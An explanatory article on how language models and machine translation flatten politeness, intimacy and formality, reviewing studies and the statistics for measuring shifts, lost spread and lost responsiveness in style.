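# Neutralisation bias: why language models flatten polite, intimate and informal writing

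## What does it mean for a language model to neutralise style?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Neutralisation bias is the tendency of its output to be nearer the middle of a style scale than the human text it translates, rewrites or replaces. The output usually keeps the content but tends to lose the rudeness of a rude remark or the warmth of an affectionate one.

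*Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an informal Portuguese post warning that a man was not going to leave his partner for the reader. OpenAI's GPT-4 began its English translation "Don't be under the illusion that he is going to leave". The researchers' own method, built to preserve tone, produced "Don't kid yourself that he's gonna leave her for you". Both carry the warning, but only the second sounds like a stranger giving blunt advice online.

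The example doesn't quite fit the word "neutralise", because GPT-4's sentence went past the middle to the formal end. On a scale from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal), the Portuguese text scores 0.0, GPT-4's translation 1.0 and the "kid yourself" version 0.11. A rude Japanese comment from the same work is closer to the definition, since its politeness score rises from 0.25 in the original to 0.566 in GPT-4's English. Losing a text's tone and landing in the middle are failures that can occur separately.

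### Style and the scales that measure it

Style here means the choices of wording and grammar that signal attitude, closeness or social identity while the content stays the same. The two English warnings differ in style in this sense. Register is the variety of language that suits a kind of situation. "Running late, start without me" suits a text to a friend, and "I expect to arrive after the meeting opens; please proceed in my absence" suits a note to a committee. Style can vary within a register, since a chat message can be gruff or sweet and still read as a chat message.

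Nobody has a single number for style as a whole, so researchers pick particular scales and ask native speakers to rate texts on them. They then train a style scorer, a model that imitates those ratings, and run it on new text. Havaldar and colleagues worked with politeness, intimacy and formality, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and their sample sentences show what the numbers track:

- **Politeness.** "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.024. "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scores 0.465.
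- **Intimacy**, meaning whether a text reads as passing between strangers or between people who are emotionally close. "Happy New Year!" scores 0.372, and the same greeting with more exclamation marks and "Love u" scores 0.681.
- **Formality.** "uh, can i have more details pls?" scores 0.044. "Could you provide more details, please?" scores 0.989.

"Love u" adds something that "Happy New Year!" does not contain, so "same content" is an approximation, and Havaldar and colleagues concede that one cannot always change a text's style without changing its content. In the politeness pair, the sentence that scores 0.465 falls within the 0.4 to 0.6 band they count as neutral, yet its tone is clearly mild and a bit chirpy. Neutral style is therefore whatever raters put in the middle of the scale, not the absence of style.

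The scales can also vary independently. An old-fashioned love letter can be both formal and intimate, and an insult shouted at a stranger is neither.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson further divided politeness into positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments or expressions of interest, for example, and negative politeness, which avoids imposing by hedging and being indirect. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the difference with two ways of telling a colleague that a plan needs work. "I love your creativity here, and wonder if we could build on it" is positive politeness, while "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" is negative. A scorer might well rate the two as equally polite, so a text can become less warm and more distant without its politeness score changing.

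### How a chat model is made

A chat model starts out as a base model, which is a program that continues text. To make one, developers run a neural network over an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. If the base model is given the opening of an angry forum post, it tends to continue in the same style. If it is given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

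Instruction tuning turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example requests paired with suitable answers, using far less text than in the original training, and it learns to treat what a user types as a request and to answer in the manner of the examples. In preference tuning, the next stage, the model produces several answers to the same request, human raters (or another AI model applying written criteria) choose the best one, and further training makes answers like it more likely. Developers often train a separate model to predict the raters' choices, so that it can score many more answers than people could read. They may add other stages, such as practice on problems with checkable solutions.

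A system prompt comes after training and doesn't change the model's weights. It contains instructions, often hidden from users, that a company places before the user's first message. For example, it might tell the model to be brief and friendly. The same model can therefore sound different in two products, and a researcher who uses it through a programming interface may not get the style that people see in the app.

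Sampling comes last. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one token is drawn using those probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts them before the draw. Suppose only two continuations are possible, "going to" at 80% and "gonna" at 20%. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5 "gonna" falls to about 6%, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 33%. (Each probability is raised to the power of one over the temperature, then all are rescaled to add up to one.) Near temperature zero, the most likely token is almost always drawn.

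A low temperature can thus narrow style by itself when the casual or rude variant is less likely. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it makes every unlikely token more probable, including nonsensical ones, without specifically favouring rude words where they fit. Havaldar and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 1, so a low temperature does not explain their findings.

### The older idea: levelling out in human translation

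They found that translations cluster in the neutral band while native speakers' own writing reaches the extremes, and they described this as a bias towards neutrality. An earlier paper, *How Translation Alters Sentiment* (Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko, 2015), found that positive and negative Arabic social media posts often became neutral when translated into English, whether by humans or machines. Sentiment is partly a matter of content, so this finding is related to the one about style but is not an instance of it.

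Translation scholars had suspected human translators of something similar for decades. In *Descriptive Translation Studies*, first published in 1995, Toury (2012) proposes a "law of growing standardization". Every culture has a stock of ready-made expressions. A good writer takes one and gives it a special function in one text, and translators tend to replace it with a stock expression. His example is the lawn in *The Great Gatsby*, which runs up from the beach, jumps over sundials and reaches the house, "drifting up the side in bright vines". Here "drifting up" is part of an image of a runner clearing hurdles. Three translators, working independently into German, French and Hebrew, each chose a phrase that goes more readily with lawns and vines; the Hebrew one is just "to climb". Their versions keep the sense but weaken the image. Toury also calls the result "flattening", and he adds that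 translators conform more where translation has a marginal place in the culture.

Mona Baker, who pioneered the use of large text collections to study translation, included a related idea in a 1996 list of four proposed universals of translation. She called it levelling out, the tendency of translated text to "gravitate towards the centre of a continuum". She expected translations into English to be more alike in features such as sentence length and range of vocabulary than texts originally written in English.

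Pym, in *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, objects that Baker's four universals overlap heavily and mostly restate Toury's one law. He also finds them contradictory. One says that translations move towards the centre, while two others say that they become simpler and more explicit, and a text that keeps getting simpler moves towards an extreme. This objection seems right about Baker's wording but less damaging to the idea. A body of translations can become simpler on average and more alike at the same time, by clustering around a new, simpler centre. The contradiction disappears if we use separate terms for a change in the average and a change in the variety.

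It is uncertain whether human translators level out. Redelinghuys (2016), in *Levelling-out and register variation in the translations of experienced and inexperienced translators*, takes the hypothesis to be that chatty and official texts drift towards a neutral middle register in translation. She compared translations with untranslated texts and found little evidence for it, because the registers stayed distinct. The earlier studies she reviews have conflicting results. Sara Laviosa, for example, found that translated newspaper articles were more uniform than untranslated ones in their share of content words, but did not find the same in narrative prose. Research on human translators is therefore a good source of hypotheses about language models, but weak evidence for any of them.

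Toury's companion law, the law of interference, holds that features of the source text tend to carry over into the translation. The Portuguese warning contains the word "ilusão", which GPT-4 kept as "illusion". The word can be casual in Portuguese but is bookish in English, so the formality seems to come from translating too literally, and a pull towards safe phrasing isn't needed to explain it. In another example from Havaldar and colleagues, GPT-4 translated a piece of Spanish sexual slang literally as "whistle", and the intimacy score dropped from 0.84 to 0.40. Models probably lose some style in translation this way.

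### Shift, spread and responsiveness

A language model can neutralise style in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence. A shift is a difference in average style between model text and comparable human text. A reduction in spread means the model's texts vary less in style from one to another. A loss of responsiveness means the output's style changes less, or not at all, when the style of the source or the situation changes. The invented formality scores below are for five messages, from very casual to very formal, and for the versions that three imaginary models might produce.

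| Human source | Model with a shift | Model with reduced spread | Model without responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.7 |

The model with a shift makes every text slightly more formal but preserves the differences between texts. Asking for a more casual tone could nearly fix it. The same request would not help the model with reduced spread, because its average formality is already correct and the request would shift all its outputs together without widening their range. The model without responsiveness has the right average and the full human range, so it would pass a check of those two figures alone, even though it turned the most casual source into its most formal output.

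Spread and responsiveness often fall together. In the column with reduced spread, the messages keep their order, but a step of 0.2 in the source moves the output by only 0.05. One can also fall without the other. People differ in how casually they write to a friend, and a model that always picks the typical degree of casualness loses that variety while still writing casually to friends and formally to committees. When a model writes from scratch, it has no source text to follow, so responsiveness means adapting the style to the situation. For example, a condolence note should sound different from a party invitation.

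### Neutral opinions, repeated answers and sameness in general

A neutral style is different from a neutral stance, which means taking no side on a question. "Both views have merit, you idiot" is neutral only in stance. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the two changing separately. In one study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to a language model. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people without access. People chose how much to use the model, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people themselves. When the researchers had models revise a separate set of student essays about self-driving cars, the language became more formal but also more emotional, with more positive and more negative words,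 which would be surprising if a neutral stance and a neutral tone were the same thing.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's repeated answers to one request cluster around a few likely ones. Zhao and Hawkins found something similar when they asked models to choose among eight ready-made verdicts on a performance, such as "was bad" or "wasn't terrible". They drew 30 answers per scenario at temperature 1, and in most cases a model stuck to one option where people had spread their choices over several. Mode collapse is distinct from neutrality, since a collapsed model could give the same harsh review every time, and a neutral model could write many different sentences that are all mild.

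Both are part of a broader worry about homogenisation. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that widespread use of the same few models may standardise reasoning and perspective along with language. Neutralisation bias is a narrower claim and easier to test, because it is a prediction about where the model's text will fall on a particular scale.

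## How can lost variance be measured against human writing?

The simplest test needs two sets of style scores, one for some human texts and one for the versions that a model made of them. A straight line then relates the two:

y = a + b·x + e

Here x is the style score of a source text and y is the score of the model's version. The slope b measures responsiveness, so if one source is 0.2 more formal than another, their outputs differ by 0.2 times b on average. The constant a sets the height of the line, and e is the variation in the output that the source's style doesn't explain, such as randomness in sampling.

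Shift is the average of y minus the average of x. Spread can also be calculated from the line, because Var(y) = b²·Var(x) + Var(e). Because the slope b is squared, a slope of 0.5 carries over only a quarter of the source's variance, equivalent to halving its standard deviation. Any other variance in the output comes from the residual, e.

When b is below 1, the line leaves one level of style unchanged, which is a/(1−b) if we set y equal to x and ignore e. If b is between 0 and 1, texts on either side of this level move towards it. The level therefore shows whether a model pulls text towards the middle of the scale or somewhere else. Both imaginary models below have a slope of 0.5, but a is 0.25 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

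| Source formality | Output, unchanged level 0.5 | Output, unchanged level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each model halves the standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.14. The first leaves the average unchanged, so it is neutralising in the strict sense. The second makes all text more formal except what was already very formal, so "formalising" would describe it better.

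In both columns the correlation with the source is exactly 1. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a rising line, however shallow that line is, so it cannot detect neutralisation by itself. The style alignment score that Havaldar and colleagues use for translation is a correlation, so a translator that halved every difference in politeness could still get a perfect alignment score. Their definition of ideal translation is much stricter, since it requires every text to have the same score before and after translation. They report standard deviations separately, and these do show the loss of spread. The slope is the correlation multiplied by SD(y)/SD(x), so anyone who has the correlation and both standard deviations can calculate it.

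Spread alone is no better, as the earlier imaginary model without responsiveness shows: its slope is 0, and all its variety comes from e.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human text and an instruction, then passed each output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. They fitted the same kind of line to predict the last text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty or length from that of the first. They call the level at which the line predicts no change an attractor, and measure its strength as 1−b. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, and attraction was stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. Toxicity scores soon clustered near 0, the bottom of the scale, so their spread shrank without the scores moving towards the middle.

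The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old, so the method is more useful than the numbers. The slope over 50 rewrites is also far flatter than the slope over one. If each rewrite kept 95% of the difference between two texts, about 8% would remain after 50.

### When a slope below 1 is an artefact

Random error in the source scores flattens the fitted line. If a fifth of the variance in those scores is noise, a model that copied style perfectly would still show a slope of 0.8, and only sources with average scores would appear unchanged. This looks just like neutralisation. But when variances are compared, the same noise adds a similar amount to both and makes a real loss of spread look smaller. A slope below 1 together with a lower variance is therefore better evidence of neutralisation than the slope alone.

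The ends of the scale cause a related problem, because a text that scores 0 can only stay there or go up. Any inconsistency in the model's style therefore moves extreme scores towards the middle.

In translation, the line also depends on two scorers, because Havaldar and colleagues trained a separate one for each language. A score of 0.5 in English may not mean the same as 0.5 in Japanese. If Japanese raters used the extremes of the scale less than English raters did, the slope from English to Japanese would fall even if the translations sounded right to Japanese readers. The study's comparison of spread avoids this problem because the same Japanese scorer rates both native and translated Japanese.

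### Scorers, counts and tests of spread

A style scorer measures roughly what we care about, but it is imprecise. On texts not used in training, the scorers that Havaldar and colleagues built had typical errors ranging from 0.157 for politeness to 0.255 for formality, on a scale with a range of 1. Trained scorers also tend to avoid extreme predictions, which by itself shrinks the spread of scores.

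The alternative is to count features of the text, which needs no raters and gives the same answer when repeated. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and tracked 13 markers, including contractions, first-person pronouns, commas and word length. But counting contractions doesn't detect sarcasm, and counts miss how the same words can be warm from a friend and rude from a stranger.

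Van Nuenen reports most changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. This measures shift, but splitting it by type of source also gives a rough idea of the slope. When asked to improve a story, the models cut contractions sharply in transcripts of speech (d = −1.15), less in Reddit posts (−0.53) and hardly at all in written recollections that were already formal (−0.11). He describes the last change as a slight increase, which doesn't fit the minus sign, but it is close to zero either way. The unchanged level for contractions thus seems to be near the formal end, as in the right-hand column of the table.

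The usual way to compare spread between two groups of texts is a test that the statistician Howard Levene proposed in 1960. It measures how far each text's score is from the centre of its own group, ignoring the sign, then compares the two groups' average distances using a standard test for differences between averages. Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2009) explain in *The Impact of Levene’s Test of Equality of Variances* that older tests assumed bell-shaped data and could detect a difference that wasn't there when the data had some other shape. They recommend measuring distance from the group's median, not its mean, but warn that this version often misses real differences when groups have ten or fewer members. They also warn that the original version can give misleading results when group sizes are very unequal.

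The left-hand model in the table shows how much the number of texts matters. The average distance from the centre halves, from 0.24 for the sources to 0.12 for the outputs. But with only five texts on each side, Levene's test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

In studies of rewriting, Levene's test is more likely to miss a loss of spread than to detect one falsely, partly because it treats the two groups as separate samples, whereas a text and its rewrite are a pair. The Morgan-Pitman test, from 1939, uses the pairing. *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues, 2025) updates it for comparing forecasting errors. The test relies on the fact that two variances are equal exactly when the sums and differences of the pairs are uncorrelated. In the example, the sums are 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6,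 and the differences (source minus output) are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They correlate perfectly, so five texts are enough here to detect the loss. Real scores are less regular, and Arratia and colleagues add a correction because the original test performs poorly when the data contain many extreme values. A similar test would suit studies of rewriting.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all older than ChatGPT, under several prompts. They used Levene's test to compare the variance of a single writing-complexity score before and after rewriting. They also drew 10,000 random resamples of the scores to estimate a range of plausible values for the ratio of the two variances. For the two prompts in their main results, variance fell significantly in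 10 of 12 comparisons. In the clearest case, variance fell by about half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories.

In one of the other two comparisons, variance rose instead of falling, from 0.0090 to 0.0111, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The rise is not quite significant by Levene's test (p = 0.066), but resampling gives a ratio of original to rewritten variance between 0.59 and 0.85, which would make the rise real. The results probably differ because variance squares each distance and Levene's test doesn't, so a few very unusual rewrites affect the ratio more. Publishing the scores of the outlying texts would help in such cases.

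Changes in different features can also cancel out in a single complexity score. Van Nuenen ran Levene's test on 58 features separately. Claude's rewrites had less variance than the originals in 45 of them, with a median reduction of 26%. Variance fell in 74% of features for Gemini and 60% for GPT-5.4.

He also treated each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and measured how far the points lie from their common centre. For Claude, this distance fell by only 9%. That is closer to the 26% fall in variance than it looks, since a 26% cut in variance is a 14% cut in standard deviation, and some features became more varied. Still, "26% less varied" and "9% less varied" would give readers different impressions of the same rewrites.

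Van Nuenen also tested whether each rewrite was closer in style to its own source than to any of the other 299 stories. This was true of 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. The low rates are probably due partly to a collapse of responsiveness to the source. But a model that moved every story the same distance in the same direction would also put many rewrites next to the wrong source, even though it preserved every difference between the stories. Subtracting the average shift before matching would separate the two effects.

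### Comparing whole distributions within a register

When a model writes from scratch, there is no source text to plot its output against. But we can compare a set of human texts with a set of model texts and estimate how likely it is that both came from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) build a framework on it in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* They require both sets to come from the same register because they argue that pooling registers can hide differences that go in opposite directions.

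They chose five registers in English:

- everyday conversation, from transcripts in the British National Corpus
- introductions to conference papers on language technology
- how-to articles from wikiHow
- short stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts
- BBC news reports

All the human texts date from before ChatGPT's release, so that none would contain chatbot prose. Seven instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights wrote the texts for comparison: Apertus 70B, two sizes of Llama 3, two of Qwen 3 and two of Gemma 3. Each text had its own prompt, which gave either a description of the situation, such as the speakers' ages and the topics of their conversation, or the title and abstract of a paper. No prompt included any part of the corresponding human text. The researchers used 600 texts per sample and cut each to about 400 words.

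A program then counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in every text, including contractions, past-tense verbs, hedges, passives and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development"). The linguist Douglas Biber drew up the list in 1988 to describe how registers differ. Nieth and colleagues rescaled each feature by its average and standard deviation in the human texts, so that each text became a point in 67 dimensions.

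To get one number for the gap between the two clouds of points, they used the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity that is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as texts get further apart. The squared discrepancy is

(average similarity among human texts) + (average similarity among model texts) − 2 × (average similarity between human and model texts).

If both clouds come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near 0. With the kind of similarity the paper uses, the underlying quantity is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, including how features occur together. An older measure, MAUVE, also compares whole distributions, but it uses a language model's internal representations of text, which are hard to interpret. With Biber's features, a researcher who finds a gap can look for the constructions behind it.

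Two random samples of human writing also differ slightly. To measure this, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of human texts and calculated the discrepancy between them. With 600 texts in each set, it stayed below about 0.0025 in every register. All seven models differed from human writing by more than that in all five registers, and the gaps relative to this baseline were largest in conversation.

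The Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Larger models were not consistently closer than smaller ones. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little, although it helped the smaller Llama a lot with stories and news. The researchers tried four other prompt wordings only in conversation, where the ranking of the models stayed the same.

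As a cross-check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell human from model texts using only the 67 features. It was right 92% of the time for how-to articles and nearly 99% for conversation. A single classifier for all registers was right 88% of the time, which supports their case for analysing registers separately.

A discrepancy above the human baseline could come from a shift, a change in spread, or a change in which features occur together, so it doesn't by itself show that the models' writing is less varied. Nieth and colleagues therefore added up the variances of the 67 features. This total is about 67 for human texts because of the rescaling. The models tended to have a lower total than human texts in four registers, though Apertus and the smaller Llama matched the human total in academic writing. In conversation, where the models differed most from people, their writing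 was more varied than human writing.

The rescaling may explain some of that excess. If people almost never use a construction in conversation, its human standard deviation is tiny, so a model that uses it occasionally will have a very large rescaled variance. All the models overused one such construction, bookish clauses like "to whom I spoke". A table of each feature's variance would show whether a few rare constructions account for most of the total. Until then, the conversation result is a reason not to treat a large distance from human writing as evidence of flattening. The 67 features also don't measure politeness or intimacy, so the framework is best suited to claims about formality and register.

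### Which human writing to compare with

In *Language models and language change*, Trott imagines three collections of a million documents each, one written by a million people, one by a single person and one by a single model. Trott uses this thought experiment to question the intuition that the model's collection must be the least varied. The model was trained on far more kinds of writing than any one person has read, so its documents may well be more varied than the single author's. The million people's documents may also be less varied than expected if they all post on the same forum and have picked up its habits. A model's writing also changes with its prompts and sampling settings, so there is no single body of "model text".

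The right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether readers will meet less variety once many people write with the same few models, researchers should compare model text with the work of many authors. To test whether a model makes a particular person sound less like herself, they should compare its text with her own writing. In a rewriting study, this can be the text she submitted, as in van Nuenen's work. For free writing, some researchers split a human text and have a model write the second half. A comparison within one register, such as that of Nieth and colleagues, suits the claim that models can't write the way people do in a given situation.

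A person's original draft can be a misleading baseline for editing, because a human editor asked to improve a rambling story would probably also remove repetition and some slang. Identifying what is peculiar to models would require human edits of the same drafts. Translation studies need a similar human comparison. Havaldar and colleagues compare English text translated into Japanese with comments by native Japanese speakers on the same kind of website. That keeps the setting constant, but English-speaking Wikipedia editors may already be more or less varied in their politeness than Japanese ones. Human translations of the same comments would test the model more fairly, although the native comments better show what Japanese readers are used to.

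The human and model texts also need to match in topic and length. If the human texts cover fifty subjects and the model's texts cover five, some of the missing variety comes from the difference in subjects. Length matters because rates are noisier in short texts. If contractions make up 2% of a writer's words, chance alone gives their rate a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points across 100-word texts and 0.7 points across 400-word texts. Short human posts would therefore look more varied than long chatbot answers even if the style were the same. Nieth and colleagues cut the human and model texts to the same length partly for this reason.

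The last choice is whether to collect one answer to each of many prompts or many answers to one prompt. Total variance is the variance between prompts (how much the typical answer changes from prompt to prompt) plus the average variance within a prompt. Suppose that for people both parts are 0.03, while a model has 0.05 between prompts and 0.01 within them. The totals are the same, so a study with one answer per prompt would find no loss, even though the model's variance within a prompt is a third of people's. Collecting many answers to one prompt would reveal this mode collapse but wouldn't show whether the model adapts its style to different situations.

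Nieth and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, so their variances combine differences between prompts with differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. Van Nuenen separated the two on a small scale by having the models rewrite 50 stories three times each. For a typical marker, about 83% of the variance lay between stories and 17% between rewrites of the same story. It is hard to say whether the models are unusually consistent without knowing how much one person's three rewrites of the same story would vary.

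## What happens to politeness, intimacy and formality in translation?

Machine translation changed how writers sounded well before chat models existed. For *Personalized Machine Translation* (2017), Rabinovich, Patel and colleagues trained classifiers to guess whether a man or a woman had written a text. The clues to gender were strong in the originals but weaker in both human and machine translations. In *"You Sound Just Like Your Father"* (2020), Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari put texts by a varied group of writers through Bing, DeepL and Google Translate, which made the writers sound older and more male. In *Machine Translationese* (2021), Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam found a smaller range of words and word forms in machine translations than in human text.

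*Lost in Back-Translation* (Troiano, Klinger and Padó, 2020) found that emotional sentences lost part of their emotion when translated into another language and back. The researchers recovered most of it by using an emotion classifier to choose among the system's lower-ranked translations. The system could therefore produce emotional wording but tended to rank it below blander wording.

These translation programs had no training as assistants, so a model can lose style in translation without learning to be a polite assistant.

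### Three styles and six systems

Havaldar and colleagues needed texts in several languages that native speakers had already rated for style. They used three collections:

- **Politeness:** comments by Wikipedia editors discussing changes to articles, in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese
- **Intimacy:** social media posts in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese
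- **Formality:** posts from the question site Yahoo Answers, in English, French, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese

The politeness collection comes from *Comparing Styles across Languages* (Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues, 2023). It has 5,700 comments per language, all about articles that exist in all four languages, so the topics are similar. Three native speakers rated each comment on a five-point scale from "Rude" to "Polite", and the average is the comment's label. The raters often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.186, where 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

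The formality labels are cruder, because each text is labelled either informal (0) or formal (1). With no middle label, this collection is poorly suited to detecting a pull towards neutrality, but it can still show whether informal texts become formal in translation.

Havaldar and colleagues made their 14 style scorers by fine-tuning copies of a small open model, Mistral 7B. They trained each scorer to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the human label. This training objective matters a lot for the results on spread.

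Six systems translated the texts, and the prompt for the chat models didn't mention style. Google Translate had the best alignment score (the correlation described earlier), averaging 0.58 across all language pairs and the three styles. GPT-3.5 scored 0.51, GPT-4 0.49, Llama 3.2 11B 0.48, Meta's dedicated translation model NLLB 0.45 and Gemma 7B 0.37.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the source's style score accounts for about a third of the variance in the translation's score. Random errors in either scorer would keep even a perfect translator's correlation below 1, so this probably understates how much style survives. But the correlation can be improved. The researchers' method raised GPT-4's correlation for formality from 0.48 to 0.81 when translating from Italian into French.

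They suggest that alignment can improve with model size. The evidence is weak, since GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Llama nearly matched both. The best system was a translation service, not a chat model.

### Weaker results in some languages

The researchers report that alignment is worst for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, which they group as non-Western languages. The table shows the average alignment for each target language, with Google Translate first and GPT-4 second.

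| Target language | Politeness | Intimacy | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.62 | – |
| French | – | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.44 |
| Italian | – | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.51 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.68 / 0.50 |
| Japanese | 0.47 / 0.39 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.37 / 0.28 | – |

Politeness clearly survives translation least well into Japanese, and intimacy least well into Chinese. Translations into Chinese preserve politeness only slightly less well than those into English and Spanish. Translations into Portuguese handle intimacy poorly but not formality, which Google Translate preserved better in Portuguese than in any other language. GPT-4 also handled intimacy badly in French, so a division between Western and non-Western languages doesn't fit all the results.

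Differences in the scorers' accuracy may explain part of the pattern. The Portuguese intimacy scorer had a typical error of 0.244, nearly twice that of the English one (0.127), and a less accurate scorer tends to measure less alignment. But accuracy can't fully explain the Chinese result, because the Chinese and Spanish intimacy scorers had the same typical error (0.156).

The rude Japanese comment mentioned earlier, like the Portuguese warning, seems to have lost some of its tone through literal translation. The writer objects with the verb "komarimasu", which literally means "I am troubled" but is often used to complain about a request. GPT-4 wrote "I'm in trouble if I'm asked to remove it", which sounds helpless, while the original sounds annoyed.

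### Why quality metrics miss the problem

Developers of translation systems usually rely on automatic measures of quality. Havaldar and colleagues tested two that need no human reference translation. COMETKiwi is a model trained to predict human quality ratings, and GEMBA prompts a language model for a score out of 100. Their scores correlated at 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the translation system. Neither measure had a significant positive correlation with style alignment for any of the six systems, and three of the twelve correlations were significantly negative.

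In a comparison of two GPT-4 prompts, the researchers' method raised average politeness alignment from 0.53 to 0.70, while COMETKiwi went from 0.78 to 0.77 and GEMBA from 95.18 to 95.13. A developer who looked only at COMETKiwi and GEMBA would have concluded that the new prompt did nothing.

These metrics adequately measure whether the content survived, but developers may mistake them for measures of the whole translation and choose between systems or training methods without noticing the effect on tone.

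### How much politeness does translation really lose?

The main evidence for neutralisation is a comparison of standard deviations. In native speakers' comments, politeness had a standard deviation of 0.23 in Spanish, 0.20 in Japanese and 0.20 in Chinese. When machines translated English comments into those languages, the figures were 0.17, 0.09 and 0.13. Taken at face value, these figures mean that politeness varied less than half as much in the Japanese translations as in the native Japanese comments.

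Havaldar and colleagues don't name the system that made those translations, and when they refer to the same chart for GPT-4, they give 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10 instead. The first set of figures could come from Google Translate, which is the other system they examine closely, or the two sets could cover different samples of text.

A bigger problem is that the native figures almost certainly come from human ratings, while the figures for translations come from the trained scorers. In 2023, Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues published standard deviations for the human ratings of 0.93 for Spanish, 0.82 for Japanese and 0.80 for Chinese, on a scale from −2 to 2. Dividing by 4 converts these to the scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.23, 0.205 and 0.20, which match the native figures to within rounding.

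This matters because scorers tend to avoid extreme predictions, and training on squared error encourages this. Suppose raters give 0.1 to some comments and 0.5 to others, but the scorer can't tell the two kinds apart. Its best prediction for all of them is somewhere in between. The worse a scorer is at distinguishing texts, the closer its predictions stay to the average.

We can estimate the size of this effect. If a scorer is calibrated, meaning that texts it scores at 0.3 have an average rating of 0.3, and likewise at every other score, then the variance of the ratings splits into two parts:

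variance of ratings = variance of predictions + mean squared error

The standard deviation of the predictions is therefore √(SD² − RMSE²), where SD is the standard deviation of the human ratings and RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the scorer's typical error. For Japanese, SD is 0.20 and RMSE is 0.160, so the scorer's predictions for native Japanese comments should have a standard deviation of about √(0.0400 − 0.0256) = 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the human ratings.

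Havaldar and colleagues published enough figures to make this calculation for all three languages, but didn't make it themselves. The last row of the table is for RASTA, their method for preserving style.

| Standard deviation of politeness | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native comments, human ratings | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Native comments, expected from the scorer | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
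| Translations, system not named | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Translations, GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Translations, GPT-4 with RASTA | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Compared with the expected scorer output, the unnamed system lost no spread in Spanish, almost none in Chinese and about a quarter in Japanese. GPT-4 with a plain prompt lost about 13% in Spanish, 17% in Japanese and 26% in Chinese, where the published comparison suggests losses of 39%, 50% and 50%. On this estimate, two-thirds to four-fifths of GPT-4's apparent loss comes from the scorers.

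The same effect could make translations cluster in the neutral band. If ratings followed a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.20, about 38% of texts would fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and nearly 5% would be in the extremes (below 0.1 or above 0.9). With a standard deviation of 0.12, about 60% would fall in the middle and fewer than one in a thousand in the extremes. A scorer that narrows the spread of ratings could therefore make ordinary native comments look neutral, even though they were never translated.

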